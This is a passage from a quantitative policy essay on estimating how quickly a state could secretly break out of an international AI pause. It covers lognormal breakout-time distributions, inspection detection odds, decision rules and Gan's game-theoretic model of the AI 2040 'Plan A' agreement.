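where W is the work remaining, in months at a leading developer's normal pace, and S is the covert project's speed compared with that developer's. Four months of work at a third of the speed takes twelve months. Stolen or published methods reduce W. Chips, staff and help from AI systems determine S.

Nobody knows exactly how research speed depends on chips. If it rises with the square root of computing power, a project with a hundredth of the chips works at a tenth of the speed, and an error in the chip count causes a proportionally smaller error in the breakout time. The table applies this square-root assumption to two ranges of chip counts. The 125-fold range is CNAS's interval for one smuggling pathway. The 50-fold range comes from a MIRI researcher's guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring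 under MIRI's proposed halt.

| If speed rises with | 125-fold range in chips | 50-fold range in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power itself | 125-fold range in time | 50-fold |
| Its square root | 11-fold | 7-fold |
| Its cube root | 5-fold | 4-fold |

Some evidence suggests only a weak dependence on computing power. MIRI cites early research finding that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. But researchers still had to validate many of those methods in large runs, so chips may matter more near the end of a project than at the start.

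Staff could matter as much. MIRI's researcher guesses that if the top 500 people stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. If a covert project could recruit none of them and all its remaining work was on algorithms, a breakout that would otherwise take twelve months would take about three years.

Help from AI is harder to include because it grows as the project's own models improve. A project that would take twelve months at its starting speed would finish in about seven and a half months if its speed doubled every six months. Under the same assumption, a range of 6 to 24 months at constant speed would become a narrower and earlier range of 4.6 to 11.5 months.

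### Combining the ranges

Each input now needs a range. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity they leave out any acceleration during the project.

| Input | Middle estimate | 80 per cent range | Resulting range in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work remaining | 4 months | 2 to 8 months | 4-fold |
| Computing power, compared with a leading developer | 1/9 | 1/36 to 4/9 | 4-fold |
| Effect of staff on speed | None | 0.7 to 1.4 times | 2-fold |
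| Effect of AI assistance on speed | None | 0.7 to 1.4 times | 2-fold |

The middle estimates give a breakout time of 12 months. A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one CNAS used for smuggled chips, can estimate the spread. If the inputs are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), 80 per cent of the results fall between 4 and 36 months. A planner who combined the fast end of every range would get 1.5 months, but fewer than 1 per cent of the simulated breakouts are that quick.

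But the inputs are unlikely to be independent, because a government that put many chips into a covert project would probably also assign good researchers to it. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5 in the direction that shortens breakout time, the chance of a breakout within 1.5 months rises to about 5 per cent. The median stays at twelve months, so an analyst who checked only the median would miss the change.

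The most useful result to report is the chance that breakout comes before detection and response are complete. If detection and response together take eight months, that chance is 32 per cent with independent inputs and 38 per cent with correlated ones. Both figures are conditional on the rival having decided to violate the agreement.

The chance of detection may depend on the inputs, because a larger stock of chips makes a project faster but easier to find. In the comments on *Additional Research for Plan A*, its author notes that the team's median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a covert project was "before accounting for detection". Projects that escape detection would tend to be smaller. A simulation should therefore draw the number of chips first, then use it to calculate both the project's speed and its chance of being detected.

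The *AI 2040* team has made a similar estimate for its own plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July as an attempt to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the team thinks that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The comment on *Additional Research for Plan A* gives an 80 per cent range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. Under the square-root rule, that 14-fold range in computing power implies a nearly fourfold range in breakout time.

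A rough calculation shows how an estimate of about a decade could arise. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while roughly 100 million elsewhere are used for AI research. If research speed scales with the square root of the number of chips, the project would have a two-hundredth of the chips and work at about a fourteenth of the speed, so it would take 14 years to match one year of the world's progress. But the 100 million chips belong to many developers who repeat some of each other's work, so the gap in speed might be smaller.

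### The same median with different risks

Two rivals with the same median breakout time can pose very different risks to a government. In an illustrative example, both breakout times are lognormal with a median of twelve months, but the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.4 for one rival and 0.2 for the other. Detection plus response takes eight months in both cases.

| | Wide distribution (0.4) | Narrow distribution (0.2) |
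|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 months | 12 months |
| Mean | 13.0 months | 12.2 months |
| 5th percentile | 6.2 months | 8.6 months |
| 95th percentile | 23.2 months | 16.7 months |
| Chance that breakout comes first | 16% | 2% |

The chance of a breakout in time to beat the response is

Φ(ln(8/12) / σ),

where σ is the log standard deviation and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Eight months is about one standard deviation below the median of the wide distribution and two below that of the narrow one. The spread alone makes the risk about seven times as high. An analyst who reported only the mean would make the more dangerous rival look slightly slower.

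More uncertainty can also mean less danger. If detection and response took fifteen months, breakout would come first in 87 per cent of cases with the narrow distribution but only 71 per cent with the wide one. When a rival would probably break out before anyone could detect it and respond, a wider distribution leaves a greater chance that it will be too slow.

A government may also be unsure how long its own detection and response would take. Suppose this time has a median of eight months, rather than being exactly eight, with a log standard deviation of 0.3, and is independent of breakout time. The risk rises from 16 to 21 per cent with the wide distribution, and from 2 to 13 per cent with the narrow one. Further intelligence on the second rival's breakout time would then achieve little, and the government would do better to practise its response.

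### How much a fruitless search should reassure

These calculations begin with a rival that has decided to cheat. To judge whether it has, a government can use the results of inspections. Let p be the probability of a covert project before a search and d the chance that the search would find one if it existed. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a search that finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

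A fruitless search multiplies the odds that a project exists by 1 − d. A search with a 90 per cent chance of finding an existing project cuts the odds to a tenth, while one with a 10 per cent chance barely changes them, as in the Iraq example.

A search is usually better at finding some kinds of project than others, so finding nothing also changes the distribution of breakout time. Suppose a fast project would be large enough for inspectors to find it nine times in ten, while a slow, small one would be found only twice in ten. (The numbers are invented.)

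| Possibility | Before the search | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast project, breakout in 6 months | 10% | 1% |
| Slow project, breakout in 18 months | 10% | 9% |
| No project | 80% | 90% |

The search has halved the chance of any covert project and cut the chance of a fast one by almost nine-tenths. If the other side needs eight months to detect and respond to a project, the search has removed most of the danger. A government would miss this if it asked only whether the rival might still have a secret project.

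Repeated searches reassure less if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has a hidden project, and that each search has, on average, a 20 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. If the searches are independent, ten failures reduce the probability of a project to about 3 per cent. But suppose there is an even chance that the rival can hide a project from every search, and that otherwise each search has a 40 per cent chance of success. The average is still 20 per cent, but ten failures reduce the probability of a project only to about 11 per cent. Inspectors would then learn more by trying a different method than by searching an eleventh time with the same one.

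### A model of whether detection keeps up

The chance of detection can also change over the life of an agreement. Allison and Herzog (2025) model this for secret nuclear programmes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They study AI as a tool that might help states build and hide a bomb, but their method would also suit an agreement about AI.

They give proliferators a score P for their ability to evade detection, which starts at 20 and can rise to 120. Detectors start with a score D of 50 and improve in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade their methods after crises. The chance of detecting a programme is

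0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp[0.4(P − D)]).

The resulting chance of detection is 98 per cent when detectors are ten points ahead, 55 per cent when the scores are equal, and 12 per cent when proliferators are ten points ahead. It never falls below 10 per cent, because Allison and Herzog assume that there is always some chance of a programme being discovered.

They combine this with an average of 0.05 attempts a year to find the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years:

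| Initial doubling time of P | Ordinary detector upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, with weak detection encouraging attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% |

Early investment in detection works very well against slow improvements in concealment but hardly at all against the fastest. The last column also assumes that more states will attempt a violation once they think they can avoid detection. Under that assumption, the chance of a violation is related to the chance of detecting one, so an analyst who estimated them separately would understate the danger.

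The scores are abstract, and Allison and Herzog say the model is not meant to make predictions. They also appear to be wrong that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. Their formula makes the risk proportional to one minus that minimum, so the risk would fall from 0.90 to 0.85 of its maximum, or by about 6 per cent. In their separate sensitivity test, cutting the minimum from 25 to 5 per cent raises the risk by about a quarter, which is consistent with the formula.

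For an AI agreement, the model would also need to include how long detection takes. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding a covert project within a year, their chance of success is the same every month, and a response takes four months. If breakout takes twelve months, they have eight months to find the project and a 78 per cent chance of doing so. If it takes six, they have two months and a 32 per cent chance. Members of a treaty that promised 90 per cent detection would therefore also need to know the deadline for achieving it.

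### Three ways to decide

Once a government has a distribution, it needs a rule for acting on it. One option is to minimise expected loss. Take the earlier hedge, which costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50, and let v be the chance that the rival decides to cheat. Under the wide distribution, going without the hedge has an expected cost of

v × 0.155 × 50,

which exceeds 1 when v is above 13 per cent. Under the narrow distribution, v would have to be above 94 per cent. If the government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival will cheat, it should hedge against the first rival and not the second.

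But the chance that a state cheats differs from the chance that its cheating succeeds. The *AI 2040* scenario gives a covert project a less than 10 per cent chance of being both undetected and fast enough, and concludes that the project would not be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might cheat anyway, because an agreement that slowed the United States would benefit China even if its covert project failed. China could get that benefit without cheating, but a state that expected little punishment might see no harm in trying.

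A government could instead plan for a chosen percentile. At the 5th percentile, it would prepare for a breakout in 6.2 months from the first rival and 8.6 months from the second. Since detection and response take eight months, it would again hedge only against the first. Officials using this rule don't have to estimate v or the size of the loss, but their choice of percentile implies an assumption about both. Hedging whenever the chance of a late response exceeds 5 per cent is the same as minimising expected loss when v times the loss equals 20 times the cost of the hedge. Officials who think the ratio is higher or lower would need a different percentile.

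Planning for the worst case still requires a cut-off, because a lognormal distribution gives some probability to every breakout time above zero:

| Disregard outcomes less likely than | Worst case, wide distribution | Worst case, narrow distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 1 in 20 | 6.2 months | 8.6 months |
| 1 in 100 | 4.7 months | 7.5 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 months | 6.5 months |
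| 1 in a million | 1.8 months | 4.6 months |

For the second rival, moving the cut-off from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 changes the decision. Two officials could both say they were planning for the worst but disagree about whether to hedge if they used different cut-offs. The far end of the table also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, which no evidence about past breakouts can confirm.

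The best-known official cut-off is the "one percent doctrine". According to Ron Suskind's 2006 book of that name, Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. A strong response to a 1 per cent chance can make sense, because it lowers expected loss if the threatened loss is more than 100 times as large as the loss from preventing it.

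A government that treated a 1 per cent risk as a certainty would do as much to remove it as to remove a 90 per cent risk, even if it could remove only one of them. The rule can also require contradictory actions. There may be a 1 per cent chance that a rival is about to break out, and a 1 per cent chance that leaving the agreement would start a race that ends in disaster. A leader can't act on both as certainties.

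### Aiming for three years in order to get one

Negotiators could try to lengthen a rival's breakout time instead of planning around it. A proposal written shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi borrows this idea from the Iran deal. It would set the limits of an AI pause so that breakout takes at least an estimated two to three years. Breakout would mean reaching AI that can improve itself without human help, or that can help someone carry out a biological attack.

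The margin allows for an overestimate by a factor of three. The proposal's author wants the true figure to be at least a year, so that slow institutions have time to react, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months.

How safe the margin is depends on the spread. With a median of 36 months, the chance that the true breakout time is under twelve months is 5 per cent if the log standard deviation is 0.67, and well under 1 per cent if it is 0.4, as in the wide distribution above. The invented ranges for work, chips, staff and AI assistance gave a log standard deviation of about 0.86 even without correlation, which raises the chance to 10 per cent. To reduce it to 5 per cent at that spread, negotiators would have to aim for a median of about four years.

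Lengthening breakout time to three years would require drastic steps. The author thinks that at current rates AI is only one to two years from improving itself unaided. To lengthen that time, the author would destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. Anyone could still use the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind, so destroying the leading models would add at most about that much, for a total of 18 to 32 months. Reaching three years would also require limits on chips.

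The author would let the body overseeing the pause adjust the limits as it learned more. If somebody published a more efficient training method, the body could order the destruction of the strongest permitted model and lower the limits. This is a sensible use of a probability distribution, which should change with new evidence. But a state that expected to lose its best model after every leak might be reluctant to report one.

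### Putting the estimate into words

Officials may receive a probability in words rather than as a number. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all agreed on the wording.

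In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed a fixed meaning for each phrase. "Probable", for instance, would mean about 75 per cent, give or take 12. Some colleagues resisted, and Kent called them poets. The current American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, uses a similar scale:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
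| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, a 6 per cent chance and the first rival's 16 per cent chance of beating the response are both "very unlikely". In the earlier example, a government that thought its rival 20 per cent likely to cheat should hedge if the rival's chance of beating the response is above 10 per cent, so it could not decide from the phrase alone. Using nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events, Jeffrey Friedman, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues found in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) that replacing forecasters' numbers with broad categories consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

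The directive also tells analysts to keep likelihood separate from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. Officials often confuse the two. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, advisers gave President Obama estimates ranging from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent that bin Laden was in the compound, and Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that decision makers can always condense a range of probabilities into a single one when making a decision. They would use "confidence" to indicate how much that figure might change with new information.

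It would help if forecasters also reported how much new evidence could change their estimates of breakout time. Suppose two teams both report a 16 per cent chance that a rival would break out before a government could respond. One team thinks another month of inspections would barely change its estimate, while the other expects the inspections to move it to either 2 or 40 per cent. The first team's government might as well decide now. The second team's government has good reason to wait for the inspections, provided it can still respond in time afterwards.

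In an earlier article, *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012), Friedman and Zeckhauser criticised analysts for trying to eliminate uncertainty instead of describing it. Analysts who concentrate on the most likely outcome may leave out an unlikely one that would do far more harm. In a breakout estimate, they would report the twelve-month median and omit the chance of a breakout in six months.

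### Numbers without frequencies

Critics object that these numbers suggest more knowledge than anyone has, because there are no past breakouts to check them against. MIRI's range for hidden chips and its figure for the top 500 researchers are one person's guesses, and combining guesses in a simulation can make them seem more authoritative than they did separately. Allison and Herzog share some of this concern. They compare several scenarios without assigning a probability to each because, they say, analysts lack the data to specify distributions with confidence.

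One reply is that a government judges the probability even if it never writes it down, because its decision whether to hedge implies a judgement. Writing down a number at least lets colleagues challenge it. Using scenarios doesn't avoid the judgement either, because an official who reads three of them must still decide how seriously to take each.

Analysts who are unsure which distribution is right can also give several and check whether they lead to different decisions. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of cheating, a median of twelve months and an eight-month response, hedging is worthwhile whenever the log standard deviation is above about 0.32. Officials who think it is 0.4 can therefore agree to hedge with officials who think it is 0.9, even though their views of the rival differ greatly. If some officials think it is 0.2, they and their colleagues need to settle whether it is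 above or below 0.32.

Experiments support both the critics and their opponents. Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, surveyed national security professionals about hypothetical decisions. Those given probabilities as numbers rather than words were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorer forecasters. Numerical estimates may therefore make leaders more cautious but increase overconfidence among the analysts who produce them.

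## Models of an AI agreement when breakout time is uncertain

A probability distribution for a rival's breakout time can help one government decide whether to hedge. Whether two governments would both keep an agreement also depends on what each would gain by cheating and what inspections cost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines these factors in a model of a pause between two countries, one of which leads in AI. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research. Gan takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project's work on *AI 2040* and calls the numbers illustrative.

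### The follower's shrinking window

The follower starts six months behind. It can improve through its own research or by copying the leader's methods. Copying closes 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month and at first supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the gap narrows and the follower has less left to copy. With its own research constant at a rate a, a gap of G and a copying rate of δ, it would catch up in

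ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, or about 16 in this case. But its research speeds up as its chips and models improve, so it needs only 12. Gan treats the moment it draws level as the end of the breakout. The main example also assumes an immediate response, so the response window is 12 months too.

That window shrinks even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a covert project that starts later has the same amount of research to do but does it faster. The window is 8.61 months after a year of compliance and 5.74 months after two. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a covert project would find one in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later, even though the leader would still be just as far ahead.

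### Two limits on monitoring

Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

These figures combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling advanced AI, and the costs of development. Gan assumes, for example, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause. Surviving with half the control is worth 3, and pausing costs 0.2, so the payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent and the cost is 0.8, so the payoff is 1.0. Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence.

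Let m be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a violation were under way. Their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A violator that they find in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0, and one that they miss gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw), or m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

This is the least monitoring that deters. There is also a most that the countries will pay for. Monitoring costs each of them 27m, and either can refuse the agreement and race instead, so both join only if

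2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, or m ≤ 0.0556.

That is one finding every 18 months. Both limits can be met only if the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). The follower's window falls to that length in month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
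| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

In month 24 inspectors could still deter a violation, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

A fairly low chance of detection is enough to deter a breakout. A successful breakout gains the violator 0.7 compared with complying, while a failed one loses it 1.5. Complying is therefore the better choice once the chance of being caught exceeds 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32 per cent. At that level of monitoring, a country that still tried to break out would have a 68 per cent chance of success.

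The inspections in this example protect the agreement only by making cheating unattractive, so a government can accept those odds if it trusts its rival to make this calculation, but not if it assumes the rival will cheat regardless. To cut a breakout's chance of success to 10 per cent with a 12-month window, inspectors would have to make 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times what either country would pay for. At the highest level they would pay for, an attempted breakout would still succeed 51 per cent of the time.

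### What moves the date

Month 18.9 depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot begin |
| A response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
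| The follower copies less and does more research of its own | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot begin |

(The game stops at month 31.8 because the pause itself ends after 36 months, and the leader would restart on schedule before a later breakout could succeed.)

The follower's own research matters because, unlike copying, it speeds up as computing power grows. In the main example the follower's research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which under the square-root rule takes 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. That suits a covert project with a small hidden stock of chips, but not a country that could turn most of its chips to a breakout. ChinaTalk's total for China is about a fifth of what Epoch AI thinks five American companies hold, which would give 44 per cent of the leader's speed under the same rule. In Gan's nearest case, 42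 per cent, the window opens at 7.6 months and the agreement can hold only until month 2.5.

The result also depends on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes it. But the leader then restarts and, in month 39.6, still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If reaching that level first were all that mattered, the follower would gain little by breaking out. Gan's assumption better fits a capability that a state could use at once, such as finding vulnerabilities in a rival's military networks.

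The threat to race in response to a violation must also be believable. In the main example, a country that finds a violation gets a payoff of 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting, so it races. Gan also tests the much higher risks from the paper's simulations, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower win than race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers this risk, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

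Lower risks cause the opposite problem. If full-speed development has a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the threat to race is believable from the first day. But a pause is then only slightly better than a race, so at the same monitoring cost the agreement can hold for only a few days. A government's estimate of AI's danger therefore affects both what it will pay for inspections and whether its rival believes its threats. A response other than racing, such as disabling the violator's data centres, might avoid the problem.

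### Adding doubt about the window

Gan assumes that both countries know how long the follower's window is, and says that a richer model would need to include uncertainty about capabilities. The results below extend Gan's formulas to include a simple version of this uncertainty, and do not come from the paper.

Suppose the leader knows only that the opening window has a median of 12 months and follows either the wide distribution from the earlier comparison (log standard deviation 0.4) or the narrow one (0.2). The follower knows its own window. The payoffs and the immediate response stay the same.

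| | Wide distribution | Narrow distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile of the window | 6.2 months | 8.6 months |
| Findings a month needed to deter at that window | 0.062 | 0.044 |
| Possible rivals left undeterred at the ceiling of 0.0556 | 8% | 0.3% |
| The same, if a response takes two months | 23% | 7% |
| Leader's best average payoff from an agreement (racing pays 1.00) | 0.94 | 1.22 |

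The two cases differ only in how uncertain the leader is about breakout time. A leader that plans for the 5th percentile accepts the agreement under the narrow distribution but refuses it under the wide one, where that percentile is 6.2 months, less than the critical 6.89.

The verdicts are close, though. The agreement would pass under the wide distribution if monitoring cost a tenth less. Under the narrow one, a planner preparing for the worst 1 per cent of cases would accept it (7.5 months), but one preparing for the worst 1 in 1,000 would refuse (6.5 months).

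The 8 and 0.3 per cent are the shares of possible followers whose windows are so short that they would gain by cheating even under the most monitoring that both countries would buy. At that ceiling the leader has already spent its whole gain from the agreement on inspections, so any risk of cheating leaves it worse off than racing. It would do better to buy less monitoring and accept a higher risk of cheating. Under the wide distribution its best choice is about 0.045 findings a month. One possible follower in five would then cheat, and the agreement would be worth 0.94 on average, slightly less than a race.

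A leader that weighs probabilities therefore makes the same decision here as one that plans for the 5th percentile, so worst-case planning isn't why the agreement fails. The leader must either pay to deter followers faster than the one it probably faces or accept that some of them will cheat, and under the wide distribution neither option makes the agreement worthwhile. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would be worth about 1.6 under the same distribution, and the leader would readily accept it.

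The calculation assumes that the follower knows its own window. If the follower were as unsure as the leader, it would have to judge a breakout by its average chance of success. About 0.030 findings a month would then deter it under the wide distribution, slightly fewer than the 0.032 needed when everyone knows the window is 12 months. The requirement falls because the distribution's mean, 13 months, is longer than its median. In this model, uncertainty does harm only when the follower knows something the leader doesn't, as Fearon's account of private information would suggest. A follower's engineers probably know how many chips they have hidden but not whether their next training run will work, so a real case would fall between the two.

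Uncertainty also shortens the agreement. If the narrow distribution keeps its shape while its median follows Gan's declining path, its 5th percentile drops below 6.89 months about eight months into the pause. The leader would then stop renewing the agreement, almost a year earlier than if it knew the window.

Gan leaves out false alarms, which would make matters worse. If inspectors had a 1 per cent chance each month of wrongly reporting a violation (an invented figure), a 36-month pause would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one false report.

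### Hidden chips in *AI 2040*

Gan uses Plan A, the agreement in *AI 2040*, as a test case. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Development resumes slowly and openly, pauses in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and continues in 2040. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* a recommendation rather than a prediction. It still built a separate model of covert projects to test whether the plan could survive cheating.

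The scenario's first step is to find the chips, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), a column for a Japanese consultancy, summarises the method. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents have to declare them, and within a year governments account for the chips of every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's computing power. They can't trace about 1 per cent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers and because owners have scrapped some chips. Governments find half of the untraced chips using satellite images. For the rest, they offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

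The various figures for hidden chips measure different things. The last column below is calculated from the square-root rule and the team's assumption that AI research uses about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

| Share of chips | What it measures | H100-equivalents, out of 200 million | Time for a covert project to match one year of the world's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
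| 1.5% | Existing chips that governments fail to track down, in Astral Codex Ten's account | 3 million | 6 years |
| 1% | The most that each side believes the other is hiding after the first year, in the scenario's main text | 2 million | 7 years |
| 0.5% | The median amount that a competent Chinese effort could divert, in the covert-project model | 1 million | 10 years |
| 0.25% | The project in the branch of the scenario in which China cheats | 500,000 | 14 years |

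The 0.5 per cent that one state could divert happens to equal the share of sales still untraced after the satellite search, but the untraced share includes scrapped chips and chips with many different owners.

The 1.5 per cent figure is just above the top of the covert-project model's 80 per cent range, so it is better read as a pessimistic limit than as a best guess. It is also unclear which total the figure refers to, because Astral Codex Ten first applies it to all existing chips and later to China's. If China had 14 per cent of the world's chips, as ChinaTalk estimated for 2025, then 1.5 per cent of China's chips would be 420,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 500,000 in the scenario. A project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would be seven times as large.

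The team's median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents doesn't match the table's 0.5 per cent either, since it is 0.75 per cent of 200 million. This is probably because the world's stock grows during 2029. Hamamoto reports that the scenario equates 0.001 per cent of that stock with 2,800 H100-equivalents. This implies a total of 280 million, and 0.5 per cent of that is 1.4 million, which is close to the team's median.

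The project in the scenario is small enough to be plausible. It has fewer chips than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, although many of those will have worn out by 2029.

### Twelve months or more than a decade

In Gan's model the follower breaks out in a year, while the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to need more than ten years. Most of the difference comes from their different endpoints. Gan's follower only has to match a leader that has stopped six months ahead of it. The covert project has to reach a decisive advantage on its own, which means going well beyond anything the agreement permits.

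A reader of the scenario calculated that its covert project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. Without an agreement, the scenario has superintelligence arriving around 2030. The reader asked why a project that could read nearly all the world's published algorithms would take more than ten years to do about one year's work. A member of the scenario's team replied that chips drive progress and the project has very few of them.

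The answer depends on whose chips the project is compared with. The table's 14 years comes from comparing the project with the whole world's AI research. The team has also said that a covert project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the agreement. Under the square-root rule, such a project would take five and a half years to match one year of a leading company's work. If the world's companies mostly repeat each other's research, the second comparison is better, and the covert project could finish before 2040.

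A more efficient training method could shorten breakout time further. Some critics expect researchers to find one that needs far fewer chips, and under Plan A the researchers would publish it. A member of the team replied that sudden improvements that work with little computing power have been rare. That is fair evidence about the past, but a worst-case planner would want to know how rare such improvements have been.

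The two models also differ on what happens as the world builds more chips. By 2034 the scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents, according to Hamamoto, 300 times as many as in early 2029. The stock doubles every seven to nine months, not much slower than in Gan's model. Gan's follower uses its share of this growth to break out faster. In Plan A, inspectors watch the factories and send all new chips to monitored data centres, so the covert project has only the chips it hid at the beginning. If the inspectors succeed, they remove the main cause of the shrinking window in Gan's model.

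To be sure that nobody had secretly added another 500,000 chips, inspectors in 2034 would need to account for more than 99.999 per cent of the world's chips, because 500,000 is 0.25 per cent of 200 million but less than 0.001 per cent of 60 billion.

Critics of the plan, including the researcher Tom Davidson, call the extra chips "dry tinder", because both countries could use them to race if the agreement collapsed. To reduce this risk, the scenario places China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where each country's rival could easily attack them. Each side expects to lose its new chips if the agreement fails. This could deter open withdrawal, but it doesn't help inspectors find a covert project.

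### Overtaking and breakdown

Romeo Dean, who made the leakage estimates for the scenario, puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the agreement at about 20 per cent. He includes projects that are only on course to overtake it but force the other countries to act. The team's model gives a chance of about 10 per cent that a project matches top human experts undetected before 2040. Dean's estimate is higher even though it allows for the possibility that neither side attempts a covert project, so he seems to think the model is missing something or that many dangerous projects would be discovered late.

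One of Dean's co-authors estimates that the agreement has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. At a constant rate, that would be nearly 7 per cent a year. Dean considers a successful covert project about 1.3 times as bad as a breakdown, but by his figures breakdown is still roughly twice as serious a risk.

Fear of a covert project could itself cause an agreement to break down, and the headline figure of 50 per cent doesn't separate that cause from others. Astral Codex Ten cites past arms control, including the Iran deal and New START, as the clearest precedent. If AI agreements end as those did, most of the 50 per cent comes from changes of government, disputes over other issues and second thoughts about the bargain, and better chip counts would do little to reduce it.

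Dean says the team has analysed a possible American covert project less closely than a Chinese one and assumes the two would be about the same size. Beijing would want a much better analysis of the American project before it signed. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. They also report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Hamamoto gives the range for five of the authors as 3 to 15 per cent.

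These are political judgements that neither model could have produced. Gan's model can show which assumptions an agreement depends on, such as the price of monitoring, the follower's own research and whether hidden projects benefit from the growth of computing power. It can't predict whether governments will use an opportunity to cooperate. Even in the months when an agreement can hold, mutual racing remains a stable outcome in the model, as in a stag hunt.

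An outside critic of *AI 2040* argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would make all computing power visible to each other but gives them no procedures for making decisions. That omission affects response time. In Gan's main example, a two-month delay would end the agreement eight months sooner.
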